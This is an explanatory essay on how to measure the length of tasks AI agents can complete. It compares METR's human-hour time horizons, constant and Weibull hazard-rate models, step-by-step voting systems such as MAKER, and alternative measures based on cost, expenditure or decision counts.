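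Timing people is expensive too. Rein put the cost of the human baselines for HCAST between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, though he said creating the tasks was the most expensive and difficult part. The cost grows with task length. At $100 an hour, the rate METR assumed in its 2023 call for tasks, three successful attempts at a 40-hour task cost $12,000. If half of all attempts fail, and the failures take as long as the successes, the cost rises to $24,000 for one task and $2.4 million for a hundred.

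Human baseliners often fail, and only 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the 2025 paper succeeded. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the baseliners using the same method as for the models. It came to about an hour and a half, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider the figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. Still, an evaluator who wants completion times from three successful attempts at a 40-hour task should expect to pay for many more than three attempts.

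One way to ease the scarcity is to drop automatic scoring, which would allow much more ordinary long work. Rein mentioned having a language model or a person review the results, and collecting tasks from work people have already done. But human review is slow. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. Evaluating these two tasks required the papers' original authors to review what the agents wrote and the research team to spend over a hundred hours reading the logs.

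If an evaluator keeps automatic scoring, the long tasks will probably tend to require specialised knowledge. Faster code for a graphics chip, a repaired language model and a pair of matching fingerprints all take experts a long time to produce, but a program can check them quickly. Few long tasks in an ordinary office can be checked this way. Specialised tasks are also harder to time because, as Rein pointed out, the people who can do them are harder to find, charge more and fail more often.

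The kind of work that fills the longest tasks affects what they measure. A person may need hours to read up on attacks against MD5, whereas a language model may have learned about them in training. Those hours count towards the task's length, but an agent that skips them hasn't shown that it could get through four rounds of debugging without losing track of the first.

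## The view that a long task is a chain of short steps

The invented debugging session took five hours, but its longest round took only 70 minutes. An agent that could get through each round as it came up would have finished the whole task. This supports another view of length, that a long task is just many short ones in a row and is harder only because each step is another chance to fail. If so, long work needs no special ability, and an agent whose steps are reliable enough can do work of any length.

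### Small errors over many steps

The case for this view starts with the same arithmetic as the bundle of mathematics problems when every answer had to be correct. In a chain, one wrong step can spoil the result under any scoring rule. If a language model cannot repair its mistakes, raising its accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest chain it can manage ten times longer, although the improvement would look negligible on an exam of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can give an illusion of slowing progress.

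They also tested models on a task that requires no planning. The model gets a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Models that reason before answering did far better. Given many words at once, GPT-5 could handle more than 2,100 steps in one response, and Claude 4 Sonnet could handle 432.

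Part of the decline came from per-step accuracy falling as the task went on, which the simple arithmetic leaves out. Models without reasoning were more likely to make mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Still, as this view predicts, a model that could do every step failed when the task had enough steps.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the same idea to METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch given no failure so far. A radioactive atom has a constant hazard rate, meaning it is as likely to decay in the next minute as in any other, however long it has lasted. Ord proposed that AI agents fail in roughly this way, with the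 minutes measured in human working time, so an agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life.

The formula follows from equal steps with independent chances of failure. Suppose a task of length *t* consists of steps of length *d*, and the agent completes each one with probability *q*. There are *t*/*d* steps and the agent must complete them all, so its chance of success is

$$S = q^{t/d}.$$

At the 50% horizon, *T*, this chance is one half. That fixes the reliability of a step at

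$$q = 2^{-d/T},$$

and putting this back into the first formula gives

$$S = \left(2^{-d/T}\right)^{t/d} = 2^{-t/T}.$$

The length of a step cancels out, so nobody has to decide what counts as one step. Ord points out that the predicted chance of success is the same whether we treat an hour's work as a single task, six equal parts or dozens of unequal ones.

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the formula can be set beside METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1, which the first section used:

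| Task length | Constant hazard rate | METR's curve, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (half the horizon) | 71% | 67% |
| 2 hours (the horizon) | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours (twice the horizon) | 25% | 33% |
| 8 hours (four times the horizon) | 6% | 20% |

The 80% horizon is the length at which the formula gives 0.8:

$$t = T \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.322\,T$$

That is about a third of the 50% horizon, or 39 minutes for this agent. Ord puts the 99% horizon at about a seventieth of the 50% horizon and the 99.9% horizon at about a seven-hundredth, or ten seconds for this agent. If horizons keep doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

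The formula also explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both days right.

### How well the formula fits

Ord drew his curve over METR's published results for six agents. Judged by eye, his curve fitted some agents better than METR's did and others worse, and the two curves fitted about equally well overall. He preferred his because it needs only one number per agent, while METR's needs two.

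Ord did no formal test and called the results only suggestive. He did not claim that the hazard rate was exactly constant or that the pattern would hold for other kinds of tasks. It did not seem to hold for people. METR's human baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would give them a 6% chance on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their mistakes. He also noted that the figures combine strong and weak baseliners. The weak ones fail early, leaving mostly strong ones, which flattens the combined curve even if each person has a constant hazard rate.

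The 80% horizons fit less well than the curves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reports an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of two hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a ratio of 0.18. The ratios in METR's 2025 paper are between a quarter and a sixth. Noise would put some ratios above a third and some below, but all of these are below. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted a reanalysis in which every agent's hazard rate fell over the course of a task.

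Agents' consistency from one run to the next is a bigger problem for the idea that each step has an independent chance of failure. METR found that all six of GPT-5's runs had the same result on about two thirds of tasks near its horizon. If the result depended on luck at each step, each run on such a task would be roughly a coin toss, and all six would match on fewer than one task in ten. Whether the agent succeeds therefore seems to depend mostly on which subtasks a task contains. Longer tasks contain more subtasks, so they are more likely to include one that the agent can't do. This can produce a curve like Ord's even if the agent never fails by bad luck.

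*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a post written in reply to Ord, takes this further and treats a task as exactly as hard as its hardest subtask. It represents each subtask by one random number and the agent's ability by a fixed quantity of random numbers. The agent succeeds if it has the highest number. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so with *a* numbers for the agent and *n* for the task, the chance of success is *a*/(*a* + *n*). If *n* is proportional to the task's length, this formula gives METR's logistic curve with a slope of exactly 1. The slopes fitted to METR's data for 14 models lay between 0.71 and 1.13, so the formula matches the data about as well as Ord's does. Ord replied that his formula was only a first approximation, and suggested a series of steps of varying difficulty, all of which the agent must pass.

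METR's data aren't enough to determine which account is right, but the difference matters for making agents do longer work. If an agent fails a step by chance, it can overcome this by trying the step several times and comparing the answers, but that won't help if it can't do the step at all.

### Finishing long work through short calls

If long tasks are chains of short steps, a system should be able to finish one by doing each step separately and checking it before going on. Around 2018 the nonprofit Ought, drawing on proposals by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, studied this idea under the name *factored cognition*. Ought wanted to know whether people who each worked for a few minutes, and saw only their own part of a problem, could together solve problems that normally take one person much longer. In one experiment, programmers took short turns at a problem, each continuing from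 the code and notes the previous ones had left. The motive was partly safety, since a person might be able to check small pieces of an AI system's work when the whole was too much to check.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took the idea to an extreme with a system called MAKER. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out all the moves in one response usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) and failed almost completely with more.

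MAKER makes a fresh call to a language model for every move. Each call contains the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if that disk didn't move on the previous turn, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model replies with one move and the new positions, which go into the next call. Each call omits the rest of the history, so earlier reasoning can't interfere with the choice of move.

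A single wrong move would still ruin the result, so MAKER puts every move to a vote. It keeps asking for answers until one has *k* more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability *p*, and all its wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, then the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, this works out as follows:

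| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a thousand | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Requiring a lead of one more vote makes errors about a thousand times rarer, so the system can handle far longer tasks at modest extra cost per step. Meyerson and colleagues show that the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, where *s* is the number of steps. For a 95% chance of success, the model in the table needs a lead of two for 10 disks and three for 20. The 20-disk puzzle has about 1,000 times as many moves and costs about 1,500 times as much. The votes on one move can run in parallel, but the moves must be made in order, so the extra calls improve reliability without making the system faster.

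Voting works only if each call is short. If each call covered 10,000 moves, the same model would produce a flawless answer about once in 22,000 attempts, and the flawed answers would have errors in so many different places that hardly any two would match.

Meyerson and colleagues also discard any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (pieces of words). They noticed that answers tend to run long when the model's reasoning goes wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Repairing badly formatted answers would have been cheaper, but the faulty reasoning that leads to a bad format often leads to a wrong move too. Discarding these answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

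MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and requiring a lead of three votes. Most moves needed only the first three votes. One needed 18 before the right answer won, because the model kept reading a list of disks from the wrong end and mistaking the bottom disk for the top one.

### What the puzzle supplied

MAKER shows that a language model that makes occasional mistakes can still complete a very long chain of steps. But several features of the puzzle made this much easier. The prompt included the strategy, so the system didn't have to work out what the steps were. The remaining moves depend only on the positions of the 20 disks and the previous move, so the system could discard the rest of the history. Each step also has exactly one right answer under the strategy, so two votes agree only if they are identical. For work such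 as writing code, where good answers rarely look alike, Meyerson and colleagues suggest having another model judge whether two answers are equivalent.

The puzzle isn't a long task by METR's method if the baseliner has a computer. Someone moving one disk a second would need about 291 hours to make all the moves, but a programmer could print them all in a few minutes by writing a short program. Meyerson and colleagues concede that code would solve the puzzle, but reply that they wanted to test how many steps a language model can carry out. That is a fair answer for an experiment, but in practice ordinary software is good at applying a fixed rule to a small amount of information. MAKER's method is therefore useful mainly where the steps are as orderly as in the puzzle but each one requires understanding language.

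Some real work is a chain of short steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) mentions translating a written proof into a formal language that a computer can check. The written proof supplies the plan, each stage can use earlier results without repeating their proofs, and the computer finds errors at once. The paper also mentions refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does, but this is a chain of short steps only if the conventions are already settled and the tests are good. Meyerson and colleagues mention processing tax returns. Each return is a chain of small decisions with written rules, but processing a million returns is a set of independent tasks.

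The Windows XP installation only partly fits this view. A worker can list its steps in advance, but a setting missing from the first step doesn't show until the installer stops and waits for a click, so the worker can't check the steps one at a time. Debugging the online shop fits worse. The engineer could write notes for a successor after every round, but wouldn't know what to include. For example, the label must exist before the first charge, but this mattered in round 4 only because of a freeze that nobody had foreseen.

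The method can fail even on a puzzle with a known strategy. Pushkin and Abbé tried it on Checkers Jumping, in which a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones, with one empty space between them, must change places. With 12 checkers of each colour, this takes 168 moves. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy, asked for one move per call, and accepted a move once it led by three votes, as in MAKER. The model solved the puzzle in 76% of attempts with 11 checkers of each colour and 16% with 12. Without voting, the rates were 14% and 0%.

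o4-mini had no trouble with most moves, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, usually by writing down one checker too few when a checker joined a long row of its own colour. Voting on such a move tends to confirm the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé did better by making some of the model calls longer. Whenever the votes on a move disagreed, they had the model work out eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then took a vote on those answers. The success rate rose from 16% to 56% with 12 checkers and reached 76% with 13. This method used more than four times as many tokens as plain voting.

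The miscounting seems to be an artifact of the notation, and Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might fix it. Different models also struggled with different moves, so a vote among several models might correct the errors of any one. But the result refutes the idea that the smallest possible steps are always best. It also shows on a small scale what METR's data suggest about GPT-5, that a system can fail at one step of a chain however many times it tries that step.

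### Agents that find their own steps

Defenders of the view can reply that MAKER needed a ready-made split only because it was a first attempt, and that agents may learn to find splits themselves. Meyerson and colleagues call this an open question, but they began to study it using multiplication. One group of agents proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals, solved the pieces and combined the results. With enough votes, the system got all five-digit problems and 95% of six-digit problems right. Multiplication is an easy case, though, because schoolbooks contain many ways to split it.

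*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that ordinary training does not teach models how to decompose work, and that models rarely discover good methods by trial and error on a modest computing budget. The researchers instead trained a model on artificial examples of good splits. When order doesn't matter, as in counting items in a long document, separate agents read separate parts and pass their results up a tree. When it does, as in tracking a changing value, each agent hands its result to the next. The model learns which arrangement suits a job, but people designed the arrangements.

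A split also has to suit the abilities of whoever will do the subtasks. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) studies systems that infer a short program from example inputs and outputs. One splitter, trained without regard to what the solver could do, proposed a first subtask that no single operation in the programming language could perform. In another case, every subtask came from a correct program, and the solver still failed. A division of work that suits engineers may therefore not suit separate calls to a model.

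*MetaDecomp* (Wang, He et al., 2026) comes closest to the way people approach long work. Its system extracts reusable procedures from its successful runs and stores them, including which operations depend on which. On a new task, it uses these procedures to draft a list of steps, adds any that its memory lacks, and revises the plan as results come in. The agent therefore doesn't need a complete list of steps at the start, which nobody could have written for the debugging session. But it must choose each next step well, and a bad choice can look fine for a long time. The engineer's order-number label stopped every double charge in round 1, and it might have passed any number of votes.

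## The view that human hours are the wrong measure

METR and Ord disagree about what makes a task long, but both measure its length in hours of human work. Other critics object to using hours at all, because two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI system. These critics would measure something else, such as money or the number of decisions.

### Where longer tasks aren't harder

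To test METR's assumption that every doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty, the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a kind of statistics common in exam design, which needs only a record of who got which question right. A question that only the strongest candidates can answer must be hard, and a candidate who answers hard questions must be strong, so the method estimates difficulty and ability together. For an AI of ability *α* attempting a task of difficulty *θ*, the chance of success *p* satisfies

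$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\theta,$$

where *β* sets how sharply difficulty lowers the chance.

METR's formula has the same form, with the logarithm of the human time in place of *θ*. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from the data how difficulty depends on time. They fitted a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end, which could bend to fit the results but never slope downwards. They also allowed individual tasks and families of similar tasks to be harder or easier than is typical for their length.

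The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. The spline was more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the two curves nearly coincide.

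They don't explain the flat stretch. One possible cause is the time METR's baseliners spent reading instructions and submitting their work in tasks of about ten minutes. That time makes a task longer for a person without making it much harder for an AI.

Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty for an AI. If an AI's chance of success depended only on length, about 60% of its sets of repeated runs on a task would be all passes or all fails. Fithian and Nguyen found that 83% were, so GPT-5's all-or-nothing results were not unusual.

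### Prices, videos and voyages

SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of real freelance programming jobs, each labeled with the price the client paid. Higher-priced jobs should generally take longer, so AIs should fail them more often. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found no significant correlation between a job's price and the success rate of OpenAI's o1. This surprised METR, because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as its own tasks, and in January 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa still couldn't explain it. However, prices also depend on the client's budget and how urgently they need the work, so the result is stronger evidence against using prices to measure difficulty than against using hours.

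METR found something similar with questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the decline continued at that rate, the model would still get half the questions right on a 16-hour video. Long videos may just contain more irrelevant footage, so METR tried another model on 3,000 questions with the relevant parts marked. The length of those parts made no clear difference. METR suspects that a question takes about the same number of steps however long the video is. A long video would then be like the haystack of ten million words, with more material to search but no more steps of reasoning. Video length isn't the same as human time, though, since a person can skip through a video.

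METR doesn't report time horizons for benchmarks where task length predicts success too weakly. It excludes a benchmark if, for most models, doubling task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On METR's own suite, the figure is about 1.8.

Even where human hours predict an AI's success, an hour of one kind of work may be harder for it than an hour of another. METR estimated that time horizons for using a computer through its graphical interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, so ten minutes of that work could be as hard for an AI as a day of programming.

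Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, doubts that human hours can measure difficulty across different kinds of tasks. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call the voyage three fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand and persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine would also be hard in different ways.

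METR's rule against bundles resolves the canal example, because thousands of people could dig it side by side, but not the Shannon example, because nobody could have divided up his five years of work in advance. One commenter on the essay replied that METR had observed a robust trend and didn't need a theory of difficulty to justify it. That is a good defence of the trend within software, but it gives no reason to expect the same number of hours to mean the same thing in politics or physics.

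### Several features, with cost first

A founder of Fulcrum Research who writes on LessWrong as zef proposed in May 2026 that evaluators record several features of every task. A useful feature should be measurable before any AI has done the task, be easy to interpret, follow a stable trend, and explain most of what makes a task hard. Human time is easy to interpret and has followed a steady trend, but zef doubts that it explains most of the difficulty, because a vague two-hour task may well be harder than a clearly specified one. Human time is also becoming difficult to measure, since METR has few human times for its longest tasks.

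The proposed list of task features includes human time, labour cost, the calendar time similar work takes in practice, what a client would pay, and how much information a person had to give the AI along the way. Evaluators would check which features predict success, then examine the tasks where the predictions fail and look for what they have in common.

A list of eight numbers means little to most readers, so zef would lead with the combined cost of the human and AI work needed to finish the task. People are increasingly unwilling to do long software tasks without AI help, and a cost baseline lets them use it and includes what it costs. Cost also covers teams, handovers and reviews, and it counts an expert's hour for more than a beginner's. SWE-Lancer is only a weak warning against this measure, because the price a client agreed to pay for a job can differ from the cost of doing it.

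A bigger difficulty is that AI work keeps getting cheaper and better. Suppose a job cost $600 when an engineer did it alone and costs $150 now that an agent does most of it. By this measure, the same job has shrunk by three quarters. If evaluators kept updating the costs, an AI could improve a great deal without its horizon in dollars growing, because the tasks it had mastered would keep getting cheaper. zef suggests keeping separate, dated sets of tasks, each with the costs of its time. This keeps costs constant within a set but makes it harder to compare one set with the next.

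### The budget at which people become better value

METR (2026) has also proposed a measure in dollars, the expenditure horizon, for problems where the goal is to improve a score as far as possible. It is the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. The measure uses the whole score instead of a pass or fail, and it includes the cost of computing, which the time horizon leaves out.

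METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public model-training contest in which contributors have cut the training time on eight graphics processors from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two. Each 1% gain took 16 hours of work, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounds this up to $2,500 and charts human progress against spending as a straight line at that rate.

METR then gave six AI models the record-holding code from March 2026, with 32 processors and up to $10,000 each. It reran their solutions many times, because training times vary randomly and a lucky run can look like progress. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real gains, so their horizon was zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8, which did best, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of these two models'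 ideas were good enough to use, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

People had put about $250,000 of labour into the contest by April 2026, so a horizon of $3,300 is small, but the models have since improved. The Decoder notes that METR didn't test the newest ones, and in a related contest, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* ranks Claude Fable 5 first and Opus 4.8 well behind it.

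An agent that does better than a person on $1,000 may still do worse on a larger budget, because running it twice doesn't necessarily double the gain. METR explains this with a model of apple-picking. An agent that can reach only some of the apples soon picks them all, and a second run doesn't bring the rest within reach. People start more slowly but keep finding new improvements. The expenditure horizon therefore works as a measure only while agents run out of ideas sooner than people do, since an agent that was better value at every budget would have no horizon.

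The result also depends heavily on the human line. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1% gain, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. A tenfold change in the human cost changes the horizon by a factor of 120. Since METR calculated that cost by multiplying hours by a wage, any error in the hours carries over into the expenditure horizon, where it may become larger.

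### Counting decisions in a row

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions with the environment needed to get from the starting state to a finished task. The definition doesn't use time or money. The survey distinguishes horizon from long context, which is how much text a model can take in at once, and from long-term memory, which is whether a system keeps information from one step or session to the next. By these definitions, the haystack search may need a long context if one model reads everything, but it needn't have a long horizon.

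Counting decisions is attractive partly because most benchmarks don't have human times. Chen and colleagues checked about fifteen well-known ones and found only one, GAIA, whose paper gives clear times for each level of difficulty. The papers for SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, three of the most widely used, give none.

But a count of decisions depends on what counts as one decision. An agent might run fifty commands one at a time or write a script that runs them all. Chen and colleagues treat the horizon as a property of the task and its environment, regardless of who attempts it, so the relevant number must be the number of decisions the task requires. For the Towers of Hanoi, that is over a million if the worker has to choose every move, but only a handful if the worker can write a program. For a debugging job, nobody knows the number beforehand, and afterwards we know only how many decisions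 one worker made.

### Two jobs on every scale

This example uses invented figures to compare a thousand independent one-hour mathematics problems with a debugging job. Human labor costs $100 an hour. An agent can attempt each problem for $2 and solves 670 of them, and checking the answers is free. The debugging job takes an engineer six hours alone, or four hours with $50 of help from an agent. Each problem takes 30 actions, and the debugging takes 300, each of which depends on the one before.

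| Measure | A thousand problems | Debugging job | Needs a rule against bundles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 1,000 | 6 | Yes |
| Combined cost | $35,000 | $450 | Yes |
| Expenditure horizon | $67,000 | $600 if the agent succeeds, otherwise $0 | Yes |
| All actions, by one worker | 30,000 | 300 | Yes |
| Longest chain of dependent actions | 30 | 300 | No |

The problems cost $2,000 for the agent's attempts plus $33,000 for people to solve the 330 that remain. Twice as many problems would cost twice as much. zef values cost partly because it gives one total however many people share the work, but for the same reason the total doesn't show whether the work is a bundle of separate problems or a single long job. A fuller list of features could show the difference. For example, with a thousand people available, the problems would take an hour of calendar time, while the debugging would still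 take several hours.

For the expenditure horizon, suppose the score is the number of problems solved. The agent solves 670 after spending $2,000 and then makes no more progress. People need $67,000 to solve as many, so the agent's horizon is $67,000. With two thousand problems, the same agent would have a horizon of $134,000. The apple-picking limit doesn't apply to the bundle as a whole, because every new batch adds more problems that the agent can solve.

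The expenditure horizon doesn't suit the debugging job well. If the score is only whether the program works, an agent that fixes it for less than $600 stays ahead until people have spent $600 and fixed it too. The horizon is then just the human time multiplied by the wage. Counting the remaining faults wouldn't help much, because METR requires fairly smooth progress. In the online shop, the count fell from 212 to 38 in the first round, with more than three hours of work left.

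Item-response theory doesn't avoid the problem either, because the estimated difficulty of a bundle would depend on the pass mark.

The longest chain is the only measure in the table that doesn't grow when we add another independent problem. The definition by Chen and colleagues therefore excludes bundles without an extra rule, provided that "sequential" means each decision depends on an earlier one. This matters because their definition of a task, a desired end state with a way to check it, would allow a thousand problems to count as one task. But the longest chain doesn't exclude tasks linked by passwords, so those would still need a separate rule.

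### The case for keeping hours

Most of these alternatives therefore need the same kind of rule as METR's hours, and two of them use human labour to set their prices. Hours are also easier to understand. A manager knows roughly what an engineer can do in four hours but would have to learn what an expenditure horizon of $3,300 means, and that meaning would change with wages and computing prices.

Another advantage is the range of METR's tasks, whose lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, according to METR. If METR had recorded the longest tasks at twice their true length, the error would be one doubling out of 13, which would matter for the latest models but barely change the trend since 2019. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is more serious because it covers almost four of the 13 doublings, but the best models' horizons are now far above it.

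Human time predicts success well over the whole range of task lengths, as Fithian and Nguyen themselves conclude. They also plotted estimates of the AIs' abilities, made without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time, and rescaled them to fit METR's chart. The points were almost identical to METR's. METR's numbers may therefore be better measures of general ability at software tasks than of the exact task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Someone who distrusts the hours could relabel the axis "ability" without moving the points, but the chart would be much harder to interpret.

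In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) agree that timing people is costly and noisy, but they keep hours as the unit. They estimate a task's difficulty only from whether AIs pass or fail it. For tasks with measured human times, *BRIDGE* reports that this difficulty closely tracks the logarithm of the time. They use that relationship to predict how long people would take on tasks where nobody has been timed.

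This would be most useful for tasks of a week or a month, where human times are scarcest, but it is also hardest to check for those tasks. METR's data stop at about 30 hours, and Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why the line should stay straight beyond that. If it flattens again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small error in a task's estimated difficulty could change its estimated time from a week to a month.

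## Whether long tasks are harder than their steps taken singly

Suppose an agent gets a step right 95% of the time. Multiplying gives it a 36% chance of getting 20 steps right in a row. The constant-hazard model and MAKER both rest on the view that this compounding fully explains why agents fail at long tasks. The rival view is that dependencies between steps add a difficulty of their own, so the agent would finish fewer than 36% of its 20-step tasks even though it gets 95% of the steps right when given them one at a time.

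If an agent's chance of completing a long task is the product of its success rates on the individual steps, a company can predict its performance on long work by testing it on short steps. If long tasks are harder than that, the tests will overstate how well the agent performs on them.

### Dependent steps and dependent errors

"Independent" can describe either steps or errors. Steps are independent if none needs another's result, whereas errors are independent if a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. Multiplying the steps' success rates to get the success rate for the whole task requires only independent errors. Each move in the Towers of Hanoi depends on the one before, yet a model that is given the correct position before each move may still make independent errors. Conversely, an agent that misunderstands a file format may fail every task in a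 bundle, although no task needs another's result.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that dependence between errors can push success well above or below the figure obtained by multiplying the steps' success rates. In the 20-step example, if all the errors fell in the same 5% of runs, the agent would succeed 95% of the time. If no two errors ever fell in the same run, it would never succeed, because each of the 20 steps would fail in a different 5% of runs. A success rate above 36% therefore doesn't prove that dependencies between steps are harmless, since they could be lowering the rate while clustered errors raise it by more.

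The general formula lets the hazard rate differ from step to step:

$$S_N = (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_N)$$

Here *S* is the chance of completing *N* steps, and each *λ* is the hazard rate at one step. Simple multiplication uses the same *λ* for every step, 0.05 in the example.

### Five explanations

Lawrence Chan, who worked on METR's 2025 paper, has suggested five reasons why models do worse on long tasks:

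- Long tasks are less well defined and call for judgement or taste, which models lack.
- They require narrow expertise that a model may not have.
- They take more steps, and each step is another chance of a random failure.
- They take a model into situations unlike its training, or fill its context with its own mistakes, which lead to more mistakes.
- They require managing time and other resources, which models do badly.

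The multiplication view treats failure at each step as random, so the chance of completing a long task is the product of the chances of completing its steps. A lack of taste or expertise is compatible with this view, because an agent that lacks them would fail the same steps if it got them singly. The long task would just contain harder steps. Only unfamiliar situations, a model's reaction to its own mistakes, and poor time management could make a long task harder than its steps taken singly.

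Chan thinks random failure is certainly part of the explanation, but notes that a simple count of steps can't explain why agents' horizons differ so much between kinds of work. He doubts that missing expertise explains much on METR's tasks, since models seem to know the relevant fields well.

### Hazard rates that fall with length

Gus Hamilton tested the constant hazard rate by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out. Written in terms of the 50% horizon *T*, it is

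$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}.$$

The shape parameter *k* determines how the hazard rate changes over time. When *k* is 1, the rate is constant and the formula is Ord's. The rate rises when *k* is above 1, as it does for ageing people, and falls when *k* is below 1. According to Ord, Hamilton's estimates of *k* were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. At that value, each doubling of the time worked cuts the hazard rate by about a quarter. Newer models had longer horizons but about the same *k*. For people working on tasks, *k* was about 0.37.

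The table shows what this means for invented workers who all have a 50% horizon of two hours:

| Task length | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Typical AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) | METR's curve, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.4% | 96% | 89% | 99.2% |
| 15 minutes | 92% | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% | 20% |
| 32 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 14% | 6% |

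The Weibull curve for an AI agent and METR's curve agree at eight hours but differ at the extremes. The agent's 99% horizon is about 73 seconds on METR's curve and six seconds on the Weibull curve. Ord gives a larger gap, a factor of 20, for the curves fitted to real data. METR's curve fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the fit. He concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons with any confidence.

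The choice of curve matters less for this dispute, because METR's curve also implies a falling hazard rate. With a slope of 1, the rate is 1/(*h* + *t*), so for a two-hour horizon it halves over the first two hours of a task.

If dependencies made work harder as it accumulated, we would expect the hazard rate to rise. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, argues that it does, and that success falls faster than a constant rate predicts because agents seldom notice and undo early errors. But if an agent never recovers from an error, its chance of completing a task is the product of its chances of success at each step, and any ability to recover would raise it. Success can fall faster than this only if later steps are more likely to go wrong. The review also cites METR's results as support, but Hamilton's analysis of those results found the opposite.

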